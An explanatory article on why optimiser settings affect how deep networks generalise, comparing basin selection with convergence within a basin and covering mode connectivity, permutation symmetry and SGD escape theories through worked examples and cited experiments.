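# Basin selection and convergence within a basin: why optimisation choices change how well deep networks generalise

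## Two explanations of why the path of training matters

Two training runs can fit the same data equally well, yet one network may make more mistakes on new data because the runs used different batch sizes, learning rates or optimisation algorithms. One explanation, basin selection, is that the runs end in different regions of good solutions. Another, convergence within a basin, is that they settle in different places inside such a region, or that one has progressed further when training stops. Versions of both ideas were in print by 2017, and researchers still disagree about how much each explains.

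### How training works

A neural network computes its output from its input and many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights using examples with known answers, such as labelled photographs, and a loss function, which measures how far the network's answer is from the correct one as a single number. The training loss is the average loss over all the training examples. Test error is the share of wrong answers on examples not used in training, and a network generalises well when its test error is low.

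It helps to picture the training loss as a landscape. Every possible setting of the weights is a point on the map, and its training loss is the height of the ground there. Gradient descent, the basic method of training, starts from random weights and goes downhill by the rule

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

Here w(t) is the list of weights after t steps, L is the training loss, and ∇L is its gradient, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. The learning rate, η, scales the length of each step.

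Computing the exact gradient is slow because it requires a pass over every training example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a random sample, called a batch. The number of examples in the batch is the batch size, B. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* uses "SGD" only for batches of one example and "mini-batch" for larger ones, but research papers use "SGD" for random batches of any size. The estimate is right on average, but it has a random error whose variance is proportional to 1/B, so smaller batches make the descent noisier. A higher learning rate, η, also makes it noisier because it multiplies the error along with the rest of the step. The noise scale, roughly η/B, measures the strength of this randomness.

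An epoch is one pass through the training set. With 1,000 examples, an epoch contains 20 weight updates if the batch size is 50 and two if it is 500. Runs with the same number of epochs can therefore differ tenfold in their number of updates, which complicates any comparison of small and large batches.

Most runs also lower the learning rate during training, which is called decay or annealing. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) described the usual schedule at the time as a fixed rate with an exponential decrease every few epochs. While the rate is high, the weights travel far and bounce across the steep directions of the loss landscape. As it falls, they bounce less and settle.

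The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into updates. SGD is the simplest. Adam, a common default, gives each weight its own step size based on that weight's recent gradients.

Sharpness is how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from a point, so at a flat minimum the weights can change a fair amount with little effect on the loss. Many researchers expect flat minima to generalise better, though some disagree. The argument for flat minima is that the loss landscape on new data is similar but slightly shifted, and a small shift raises the loss only a little where the landscape is flat.

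### Many solutions for the same data

Optimisation choices would have little effect on test error if the data allowed only one good setting of the weights. Modern networks usually have far more weights than training examples (overparameterisation), and the training loss then typically has infinitely many lowest points that fit the data perfectly. Vardi (2022) writes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that most of the solutions that do well on the training data generalise badly. Gradient-based training nevertheless tends to find ones that generalise well. This tendency is called implicit bias because the loss contains no explicit preference for those solutions.

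A small example shows how this happens. A model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example with inputs (1, 1) and correct answer 2. Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits this example perfectly. Gradient descent from (0, 0) changes both weights by the same amount at each step, because their gradients are equal, and arrives at (1, 1). A method that adjusts only the first weight arrives at (2, 0). Both solutions have zero training loss, but for a new example with inputs (1, 0), the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 2. The training loss doesn't indicate which prediction is correct.

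For linear models like this one, the bias of gradient descent is known exactly. Vardi explains that, in the limit of very small steps, gradient descent converges to the perfect fit closest to the starting point. This fit may not have the lowest error on new data, and Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, work out which bias would achieve that under given assumptions about how the data arise. Deep networks have no comparably complete theory. Vardi called the bias poorly understood for networks with skip connections, which include most networks in practical use, and the chapter on the subject in Zhao's (2026) monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*, still ends with open questions.

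### The two explanations

A basin is a region of low training loss in which a path can connect any two points without crossing a rise in loss. The path may be curved, though some authors require a straight one. The solutions (1, 1) and (2, 0) above share a basin under either definition, since every point on the straight line between them also fits perfectly. The loss landscape of a deep network is more complicated and can contain many separate basins.

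According to the basin selection explanation, optimisation choices affect test error by determining which basin training ends in. It supposes that many basins fit the training data about equally well but lead to different test errors. Early in training, the steps are long and noisy, so the weights can move from one basin to another. Later, the learning rate falls and the weights only descend to the floor of the basin they are in. On this explanation, two runs with different batch sizes differ in test error because they end in different basins, separated by a barrier of higher loss.

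Convergence within a basin is the explanation that optimisation choices affect test error by determining where in a basin training settles, or how far it gets. In a space of millions of dimensions, a basin's floor can be a long, nearly level valley rather than a single lowest point, and test error can change along it while training loss hardly does. An optimiser may move the weights along the floor to a point with lower test error, or leave them where they first reached it. A run may also stop while the loss could still fall considerably in some directions.

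Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) gave an early basin-selection explanation of the effect of batch size in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They proposed that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp basins until they reach one flat enough that the noise can't push them out, whereas large batches leave the weights in the first basin they enter. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) supports the rival explanation. It describes two successive parts of training that converged to solutions with different properties, and found that both solutions were in the same basin.

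How far a training run gets can change test error even when there is only one basin with a single lowest point, so it deserves separate treatment from where the run settles. Nakkiran (2020), in *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems*, constructed a case that can be checked by hand. A model has two weights and three training examples, two of which bear on the first weight and one on the second. Three random draws give a two-to-one split three times in four. If a and b are the remaining errors in the two weights, the training loss is ⅔a² + ⅓b². On new data, where both kinds of example are equally common, the loss is ½a² + ½b².

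A run that continued for ever would reach a = b = 0 with any workable settings. Suppose instead that every run stops once its training loss has fallen to a small value ε. If all the remaining error is in the first weight, then a² = 1.5ε and the loss on new data is 0.75ε. If it is all in the second weight, then b² = 3ε and the loss on new data is 1.5ε, twice as high for the same training loss. A very small learning rate leads towards the worse result, because the training loss is steeper along the first weight and the error there disappears first. A large learning rate keeps the first weight oscillating while the second settles. Lowering the learning rate then removes most of the error in the first weight, and the run stops near the better result. This difference doesn't depend on a choice between basins or on a flatter minimum. Nakkiran adds that real networks do have many basins, that a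 high initial learning rate may well influence which one a run enters, and that both mechanisms could operate at once.

In 2017, Hoffer and colleagues also attributed the large-batch generalisation gap, the lower test accuracy that often accompanies large batches, to too few training steps. They modelled training as a random walk over a rugged landscape, in which the distance from the starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps and the walk must cover a long distance to find a wide minimum. In that model a short run may end in the wrong basin because it is short, so their explanation does not fit neatly under convergence within a basin. Treating a shortage of steps as a matter of convergence within a basin requires checking that the short run and a longer one share a basin.

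The literature uses the terms loosely. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) discusses the later phase of language model training under the heading "Basin Selection Governed by Noise Scale". But its theory approximates the loss by a quadratic function around a single minimum, and predicts that small batches favour a wider minimum and large batches a deeper one. A model with one minimum cannot describe a choice between basins, so the analysis belongs with convergence within a basin.

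### What follows for practice

If generalisation depends mainly on the basin, the random starting point, the first learning rate and the batch size of the first epochs fix the outcome. No low-compute fix will improve a poor outcome later, because small steps do not carry the weights over a barrier. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) gives an example, using the strict, straight-path definition of a basin. Networks well inside a basin associated with a heuristic became more firmly fixed there as training went on, although some near the edge drifted towards the larger group of solutions. Early in training, it was possible to detect whether a network would end up following the heuristic. An engineer who accepted this explanation would take most care over the start of a run and abandon bad runs early.

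If generalisation depends on where in the basin training ends, a late change that adds little compute is enough. The main example is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which takes the gradient at a nearby point of higher loss and applies it to the current weights. Each update needs two gradient computations, so a full run takes about twice as much compute as one with SGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found that the method used at the beginning of training had little influence on the final test error. If the first SAM updates had instead steered the run towards a better minimum, a later return to ordinary training would have done no damage. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, then obtained nearly the full benefit by using SAM only in the last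 few epochs. On this account, one can use ordinary training first and improve the solution afterwards, even for a network that somebody else trained.

If the run simply stopped too soon, the remedy is more updates. Large batches can save time because many processors can share the work of each step, but extra updates reduce that saving. A run with batches eight times larger needs eight times as many epochs, and so eight times as much computation, to make the same number of updates.

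### Optimisers and the kind of solution

Engineers usually compare optimisers by speed, meaning the number of steps or hours it takes for the loss to reach a target. In their position paper *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trace this habit to convex optimisation. A convex landscape is a single bowl, so in their picture every optimiser ends at the bottom and only the speed differs. A neural network's landscape is not convex, and they argue that the choice of optimiser also changes what kind of solution training finds.

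Their mechanism is basin selection. Drawing on earlier work, they divide training into a short first stage, in which the weights jump between basins, and a much longer second stage in a locally convex region. Different optimisers take different routes through the first stage and so reach different minima. These minima can differ in properties other than test error, such as how much a network forgets when it learns new tasks. Shampoo is an optimiser that takes into account how a change in one weight alters the gradient of another, which Adam does not. When small networks learned several digit-recognition tasks in turn, those trained with Shampoo retained more of the earlier tasks than those trained with SGD or a variant of Adam, and their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions.

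The other example concerns sparsity, the property of having many weights near zero. Suppose the optimiser multiplies each weight's update by |w|^β, with β above zero. Weights near zero then barely move, so training has to lower the loss by changing the larger ones, and an engineer can afterwards delete the small ones with little effect on performance. Pascanu and colleagues accept slower convergence in exchange for a sparser solution. They also conclude that the architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and that the optimiser helps determine which of those functions training can reach.

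They answer two objections to their position. The first is that rewriting the model's parameters can often achieve the same effect as changing the optimiser. They agree, but reply that the optimiser is sometimes easier to change, and that the architecture of a large pretrained model can no longer be changed. The second is that a system should learn what it needs from data, without hand-made preferences. They reply that every training method already has preferences, so researchers may as well understand them and choose them on purpose.

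The case that optimisers change the solution is strong, but the case that they do so by selecting a basin is weaker. Solutions can differ in important ways and still share a basin, as (1, 1) and (2, 0) do, and the examples of forgetting and sparsity describe properties of the solutions, which do not show whether a barrier lies between them. The contrast with convex problems is also too sharp, since the learning rate still matters in Nakkiran's convex problem when runs stop early. The advice about pretrained models does not fit the proposed mechanism well. Fine-tuning starts after the stage of jumping between basins, so an optimiser that matters there would probably be acting within a basin, unless the new task changes the landscape enough to restart the jumping.

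Recent work supports the general claim but also limits it. In financial forecasting, where the signal is weak, *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) finds that the optimiser can determine which function a network learns even when test losses are statistically indistinguishable. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that uses the matrix structure of the weights. SGD learns the features of the data one by one, strongest first, while Muon learns them all at the same rate. When some features are misleading, optimisers that learn the strongest features first can perform better. The effect varies with the problem. In *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026), replacing Adam with Muon improved results for all three architectures on a benchmark of 3D shapes, made little difference on a peptide data set, and worsened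 results on a data set of small molecules.

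## What counts as the same basin

Whether two training runs ended in the same basin depends on the definition of a basin, and researchers use at least three. The definitions give different answers even for a network with only two weights.

The network has one input x, one hidden unit and one output. A hidden unit computes an intermediate value on the way from input to output. Here the unit multiplies x by a weight u, and the output multiplies the result by a weight v, so the network computes uvx. With a single training example, whose input and correct answer are both 1, the loss is

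L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever uv = 1. These points form two curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. At each of these points, the Hessian has eigenvalue zero along the curve and u² + v² across it, so the sharpness is u² + v². The sharpness has a minimum of 2, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and grows without limit in both directions along each curve. All these solutions compute the same function, so they make identical predictions on new data.

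### Three definitions

Classically, a minimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which gradient flow ends at that minimum. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, with the weights following dw/dt = −∇L(w). In the two-weight example, u² and v² always change at the same rate, −2uv(uv − 1), so u² − v² stays constant. A run from (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1), and a run from (2, 0) ends near (2.06, 0.49). Any two points on the zero-loss curves, however close, are therefore in different basins. If the whole positive curve is instead treated as a single destination, its basin of attraction is every starting point with u + v > 0.

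This definition fits real training badly. Finite steps change u² − v², which moves the weights from one basin of attraction to another. A real run may also never reach a minimum. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* reports that long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably, the Hessian still had small negative eigenvalues, which mark directions where the loss curves downwards. It concludes that the classical notion of a basin can mislead, and suggests studying regions where the loss is below a given value instead.

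Two points share a low-loss region at loss level ℓ if some continuous path, straight or curved, joins them without the loss ever exceeding ℓ. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) sets ℓ to the lowest possible loss to define mode connectivity, the property that different solutions are joined by paths of constant loss.

In the example, (2, ½) and (½, 2) share a low-loss region at every level, because the curve uv = 1 joins them at zero loss. Any path from the positive curve to the negative one must cross a point where u = 0, and the loss there is ½(0 − 1)² = ½. The direct route through (0, 0) never exceeds that value. The number of basins therefore depends on the loss level the researcher chooses, with two at any level below ½ and one at ½ or above.

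Linear mode connectivity allows only a straight path. The test walks along the line between two trained networks, w₁ and w₂, and compares the loss at each point with the value expected from the two ends. The loss barrier is the largest excess:

B(w₁, w₂) = max over α from 0 to 1 of { L(αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂) − [αL(w₁) + (1 − α)L(w₂)] }

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier B is close to zero. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) are not. Their midpoint is (1.25, 1.25), where uv = 1.5625 and the loss is ½ × 0.5625², or about 0.158. Both ends have zero loss, so the barrier is about 0.158 even though a zero-loss curve joins them. For (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), the barrier is about 300.

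Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, proved that in a large class of deep networks, two perfect solutions can lie in one connected set and still have an arbitrarily high barrier on the straight line between them. The proof uses a rescaling symmetry, in which enlarging one layer's weights and shrinking the next layer's to compensate leaves the network's function unchanged. Rescaling further can raise the barrier without limit, unless the weights are bounded. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SGD reaches only a small part of the set of minima, which may be why the extreme cases rarely appear in practice.

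The formula above comes from Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*. An older version, by Jonathan Frankle and colleagues, subtracts the plain average of the two end losses. The two versions agree when both ends have the same loss. But if the loss climbs steadily from 0.1 at one end to 0.3 at the other, the older version gives a barrier of 0.1 and the newer one gives zero. *BUMP* (2026) still uses the older version, for pairs of networks with nearly equal losses.

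### Curved paths between trained networks

Before 2018, the usual picture was of isolated minima, because the loss on the straight line between two independently trained networks is typically high. Two groups showed that year that curved paths avoid the rise. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, fixed two trained networks w₁ and w₂ as the ends of a curve with one movable control point θ:

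φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, with t from 0 to 1

To train θ, they repeatedly picked a random t, computed the network's loss at that point on the curve, and adjusted θ to reduce that loss. The same construction works in the two-weight example. With θ = (0.75, 0.75), the curve from (2, ½) to (½, 2) passes through (1, 1), and the loss stays below 0.0002 along the whole curve.

Garipov and colleagues tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They used VGG-16, a plain stack of layers, and ResNets, which add skip connections that carry a layer's input past it. Along the straight line between the weights of two trained networks, test error rose to between 67% and 99%. Along a curve joining the same weights, it stayed within two percentage points of the error at the ends.

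| Network and data | Error at the worse end | Highest error on the straight line | Highest error on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

Networks at different points along these curves compute different functions. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of a network at one end of a curve with those of a network 40% of the way along it, and this pair did as well as the two independently trained networks at the ends did together. Averaging gives such a gain only when the networks make different mistakes.

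Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, searched for a low-loss path between two trained networks by placing a chain of points between them. Their method lowers the loss at each point while keeping the points spread along the chain, and adds points wherever the loss between neighbours is too high. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.016 at the ends of the path and 0.032 at its highest point, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. They argued that the minima are best seen as parts of one connected region.

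The choice of level matters here too. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the loss rose from 0.043 at the ends of the path to 0.298 along it, so the two ends share a region at a level of 0.3. The experiment doesn't determine whether they also share one at a level of 0.1, because the method may miss a path with lower loss. The barrier it finds is therefore only an upper limit.

Draxler and colleagues gave a reason why larger networks have lower barriers: spare hidden units can compensate while other units change. In the two-weight example, adding a second hidden unit with weights u₂ and v₂ makes the network compute (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)x. The first unit starts at (1, 1) and the second at (0, 0). As s goes from 0 to 1, both weights of the second unit rise as √s and both weights of the first fall as √(1 − s). The sum u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ stays at 1, so the loss stays at zero. When the first unit reaches (0, 0), its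 weights can turn negative and move to (−1, −1) while the second unit shrinks back to zero. The loss stays at zero along this whole path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), whereas with one hidden unit it had to rise to ½.

Garipov and colleagues also report a follow-up by Akhilesh Gotmare and colleagues, who found such curves between networks trained with different batch sizes, optimisers and learning-rate schedules. If networks joined by a curved path count as being in the same basin, this is a problem for the basin selection explanation. These training choices cannot affect test error by selecting between regions if almost all the solutions they lead to lie in one low-loss region.

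### Reordering hidden units

Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a network that computes the same function but is at a different point in the loss landscape. This property is called permutation symmetry. If a layer has weights W and offsets b, and the next layer has weights W′, then reordering the units with a permutation matrix P changes these to PW, Pb and W′Pᵀ. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, so a network with three such layers has more than 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent copies of every solution.

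A straight line between two copies of a network can cross a loss barrier even when the copies differ only in the order of their hidden units. In the example with two hidden units, one copy has its first unit at (1, 1) and its second at (0, 0), and the other copy has them swapped. Halfway between the copies, all four weights are ½, so the network computes (¼ + ¼)x, which is half the correct output. The loss there is ⅛, compared with zero at both ends.

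Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this symmetry accounts for most barriers between SGD solutions, and that if networks are wide enough, one can reorder the hidden units of most solutions so that no barrier remains on the line between them. Before any reordering, they measured barriers between networks trained from different starting points, apparently as error rates. For a network with one wide hidden layer, the barrier was 0.02 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.49 on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 it was 0.90, which is the error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

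Entezari and colleagues could not search all the orderings, so they tested the conjecture indirectly. They made randomly reordered copies of one trained network and measured the barriers between the copies. If ordering is the only important difference between independent SGD solutions, barriers between independent networks should look much the same. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, they found that the two kinds of barrier were similar. This is weaker evidence for deep networks, because their barriers are close to the maximum and would match whatever the cause.

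Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, tested the conjecture by looking for good orderings of the hidden units. One of their methods runs the training examples through both networks and pairs the hidden units whose outputs are most alike. Another uses no data and reorders one network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. Finding the best ordering for all layers together is computationally intractable, so this method improves one layer at a time and finishes in seconds. The method that needs the most computation searches for the ordering with the lowest loss at the midpoint between the two networks, and it gave the lowest barriers.

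All three methods removed the barrier on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 a barrier remained between two ResNet-20s of ordinary width, but it fell to zero for much wider networks. On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, reordering reduced the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues found no linear connectivity early in training, even after reordering. They also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect linearly. These do not refute the conjecture, because SGD did not produce them, but they show that linear connectivity depends on how a network was trained as well as on its architecture.

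Later work has narrowed the conjecture. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that for every pair of networks, some ordering connects them, though network A may need one ordering to line up with B and another to line up with C. The strong claim is that each network has a single ordering that works with all the others, as it must for all of them to be in one basin. Ainsworth and colleagues mostly tested pairs, so their results bear on the weak claim.

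Width still affects the barrier that remains after reordering. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, found that in networks with one hidden layer this barrier shows double descent, falling, rising and then falling again as width grows. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) notes that connectivity after reordering improves with width and worsens with depth. Reordering alone is too narrow a correction for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes further symmetries in their components, and correcting for these as well can reduce or remove the barrier.

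Some networks need no reordering. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) finds that, without it, the average of two independently trained models improves steadily with width until it matches the originals. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reviews this work and relays an explanation that the two sets of weights in a very wide layer hardly interfere with each other, so the averaged network behaves like an ensemble, a group of networks that pool their predictions. It also describes networks with some weights fixed in advance so that hidden units are no longer interchangeable. When trained independently, these networks connect linearly without alignment, which is good evidence that permutation symmetry causes many of the barriers in ordinary networks.

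A barrier that remains after alignment may also come from the averaging itself. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that averaging two aligned networks can still reduce the variation in hidden units' outputs, and that rescaling those outputs repairs some of the damage. Two laboratories could therefore measure different barriers between the same two networks if only one applies this correction.

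### The definition that suits the dispute

A curved path that only a special search can find has little bearing on the dispute, which is about where optimisers take the weights. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, examined why SGD does not move along such paths. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and connected them using the method of Draxler and colleagues. The loss along the paths was often lower than at the ends, but sharpness rose steeply between the ends. They then started networks partway along a path and continued training, projecting each update back onto the path. The networks returned to the nearer end, even where the loss was slightly higher there. They moved faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, so the noise in SGD drove the movement.

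Noise makes the weights jitter across a valley. This raises the loss more where the walls are steep, so on average the weights drift towards places where the walls are gentler. The experiment measures only the push along the path, because the projection kept the weights on it. Without the projection, the networks left the path in other directions. The experiment shows that SGD would not necessarily follow a flat route between two solutions.

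Linear connectivity suits the dispute better. It requires no choice of loss level and takes little compute, since it only requires evaluating the loss at a few points on a line. It is most informative for networks that share the first part of their training. Copies of one partly trained network begin with their hidden units in the same order, so a barrier that appears between them later is unlikely to come only from a difference in that order. For the same reason, *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* compared large and small batches by switching the batch size within a single run.

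If there is no barrier on the straight path between two networks, they also lie in one low-loss region under the curved definition, since a straight path is a special case of a curved one. They may still differ in test error for a reason other than a barrier, and SGD might never travel from one to the other. Di Carlo and colleagues trained networks that shared their first epochs. As the shared period grew, the loss barrier between the networks disappeared before the rise in sharpness did.

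The formula can also miss a rise in loss. Suppose both ends have a loss of 0.3, and the loss between them falls to 0.1, climbs to 0.2 and falls to 0.1 again. The barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.3, even though there is a rise between the two lowest points. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* therefore uses the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any part of the line, which is 0.1 here. It also notes that each pair among three networks can be linearly connected while the loss is high in the middle of the triangle they form. In very wide networks, a zero barrier is even weaker evidence of a shared basin, because the averaged network may be working as an ensemble.

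Two networks can have a barrier on the straight line between them and still lie in the same low-loss region, as (2, ½) and (½, 2) do. They can even compute the same function, since a network has barriers to its own reordered copies. Aligning the networks first removes some of these misleading barriers, but not all. There are so many orderings that a failed search cannot rule out a good one, and Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width.

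A barrier is better evidence for basin selection when networks on one side of it behave differently from those on the other. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* found such differences among copies of the language model BERT that started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training data and the random initialisation of the final layer. The copies formed linearly connected clusters with barriers between them. On test sentences designed to expose shortcuts, a network's cluster predicted its accuracy much better than its sharpness did.

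## How gradient noise could choose the basin

Basin selection rests on three premises. Basins that fit the training data equally well must contain networks that behave differently on new data. The weights must be able to cross from one basin to another for at least part of training. And the optimiser's settings must bias these crossings, so that changing the batch size or learning rate changes which basins training is likely to end in.

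Gradient noise is the usual proposed explanation for how training settings affect which basin a network ends up in. Most of the random errors in SGD's steps cancel out over time, but several in the same direction can carry the weights up the wall of a basin and over the edge. A larger noise scale makes this more likely. If the weights also leave sharp basins more easily than flat ones, small batches will favour flatter basins, as Keskar and colleagues proposed.

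### Basins whose networks behave differently

The best evidence that basins differ in behaviour is the clusters of BERT models in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. In one of its tasks, MNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first. Checking whether the sentences share the same words often gives the right answer, but this shortcut fails on pairs such as "The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the nurse". A special test set contains only pairs where the shortcut fails. Another task is to recognise questions that mean the same thing, with a special test set that changes the word order.

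| Task and test data | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary pairs (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI, pairs where the shortcut fails (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Paraphrases, ordinary questions (F1 score) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| Paraphrases, reordered words (F1 score) | 0.436 | 0.424 |

The two clusters are almost equally accurate on ordinary MNLI pairs, but the larger cluster is three times as accurate on the special pairs. All 12 models in the smaller cluster scored below about 16% on the special pairs. The larger cluster also scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so its models still rely on the shortcut, though less. The paraphrase results are less convincing because the gap between clusters on reordered questions is small, and the gap on ordinary questions is larger relative to the variation within a cluster. Those clusters may differ in general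 quality rather than strategy.

Reordered hidden units probably don't explain the barriers between the clusters. When the researchers tried to align units within each of BERT's attention heads, the best match they found left every unit where it was. However, they easily found curved paths between the two kinds of MNLI model along which the ordinary loss hardly changed, so the clusters are separate basins only under the straight-path definition. Performance on the special pairs still got worse along these curves.

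None of this shows that optimiser settings choose the cluster, because the runs on each task used the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size and differed only in the random seed. Two other comparisons suggest that the training procedure can matter, though neither varied the strength of the gradient noise. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, formed no clear clusters, although the barriers between its copies were similar in size to BERT's. Training BERT's final layer alone before the rest of the network greatly reduced the barriers and mostly removed the clusters. A likely reason is that training only the final layer is a convex problem, so every run starts the main part of fine-tuning from almost the same place.

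### Escape over a barrier

In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how long a particle jostled by heat stays in a dip before it escapes over the rim. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, applied his method to SGD. They treated the steps as a continuous random motion and assumed that the noise is weak. They also approximated the loss as quadratic, both around the minimum and around the pass, which is the lowest point on the rim. The average time to escape is then

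T = (2π / |h_b|) × exp[ (2BΔL / η) × ( s / h_a + (1 − s) / |h_b| ) ]

Here ΔL is the height of the barrier, h_a is the curvature at the minimum in the direction of escape, and h_b is the curvature at the pass in that direction. The number s, between 0 and 1, depends on the path. T is time, measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

The exponent has by far the largest effect on the escape time. Suppose the barrier is 0.05 high, the learning rate is 0.1, the batch size is 50, s is ½ and |h_b| is 10. For a sharp minimum with h_a = 10, the exponent is 5 and the exponential is about 150. For a flatter minimum with h_a = 5, the exponent is 7.5 and the exponential is about 1,800, so escape takes about 12 times as long. Doubling the batch size doubles both exponents, which makes escape from the sharp minimum take about 150 times as long. Xie and colleagues argue that large-batch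 runs get stuck near sharp minima because no practical run lasts long enough to escape.

Curvature has this strong effect because Xie and colleagues assume that the variance of the noise is proportional to the Hessian, so the noise is strongest in the steepest directions and moves the weights more in a sharp valley. If the noise were equally strong everywhere and in every direction, curvature would appear only outside the exponential, under a square root, and the preference for flat minima would be much weaker. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) illustrates the effect of the noise's direction in a landscape with two weights and two equally deep basins, one sharp and one flat. Runs started in the sharp basin, with several kinds of noise scaled to the same overall size. Over 100 repeats, noise aligned with the curvature carried the weights out far more often than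 noise of equal strength in every direction.

Noise variance is only approximately proportional to curvature. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) reports that the noise variance within a layer grows as the curvature raised to a power between 1 and 2. The power was close to 1 for squared-error loss and higher for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. A power above 1 makes sharp directions even noisier compared with flat ones, which should strengthen the bias towards flat minima.

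Xie and colleagues tested their formula on very small networks, with layers of 10 units, trained on four data sets. Over 100 simulations of each escape, the escape rate depended on sharpness, batch size and learning rate much as the formula predicts. Other theories give different rates. In *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021), the rate depends on the ratio between the loss at the pass and the loss at the minimum, raised to a power that grows with B/η. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that theories based on continuous motion underestimate how fast SGD escapes at realistic step sizes. In *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022), SGD left sharp minima within about 10 steps because they were linearly unstable for it, not through a rare climb over a barrier. By contrast, *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026)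 warns that a barrier much larger than the noise scale can trap SGD for extremely long times. The theories of escape over a barrier agree that weaker noise slows escape, but disagree about how much. They cannot establish whether SGD crosses barriers in a run of ordinary length.

### Where the weights would end in the long run

Some theories avoid the question of speed by calculating where the weights would be after an unlimited time. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, did this for noise that is equally strong in every direction. For two minima, A and B, the odds of ending in A are

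p_A / p_B = √(det H_B / det H_A) × exp[ (L_B − L_A) / 2T ]

Here H_A and H_B are the Hessians at the minima, L_A and L_B are their losses, and T is a temperature proportional to η/B. The determinant of a Hessian is the product of its eigenvalues, so it is small for a wide minimum. The square root therefore raises the odds of the wider minimum, and the exponential raises the odds of the one with lower loss. Stronger noise weakens the exponential, which makes width more important relative to depth. If the minima are equally deep, the exponential equals 1 and the noise scale has no effect on the odds.

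Zhou and colleagues propose a theory of language model training that includes both an approximation around one minimum and a theorem about several minima. The theorem gives the long-run probability of each minimum and has the same form as this equation. Their experiments show the predicted trade-off between width and depth, but they did not test whether a barrier separates the runs. In one experiment they raised the batch size at different times, and the loss curves all ended on the same path, which they acknowledge their theory cannot fully explain.

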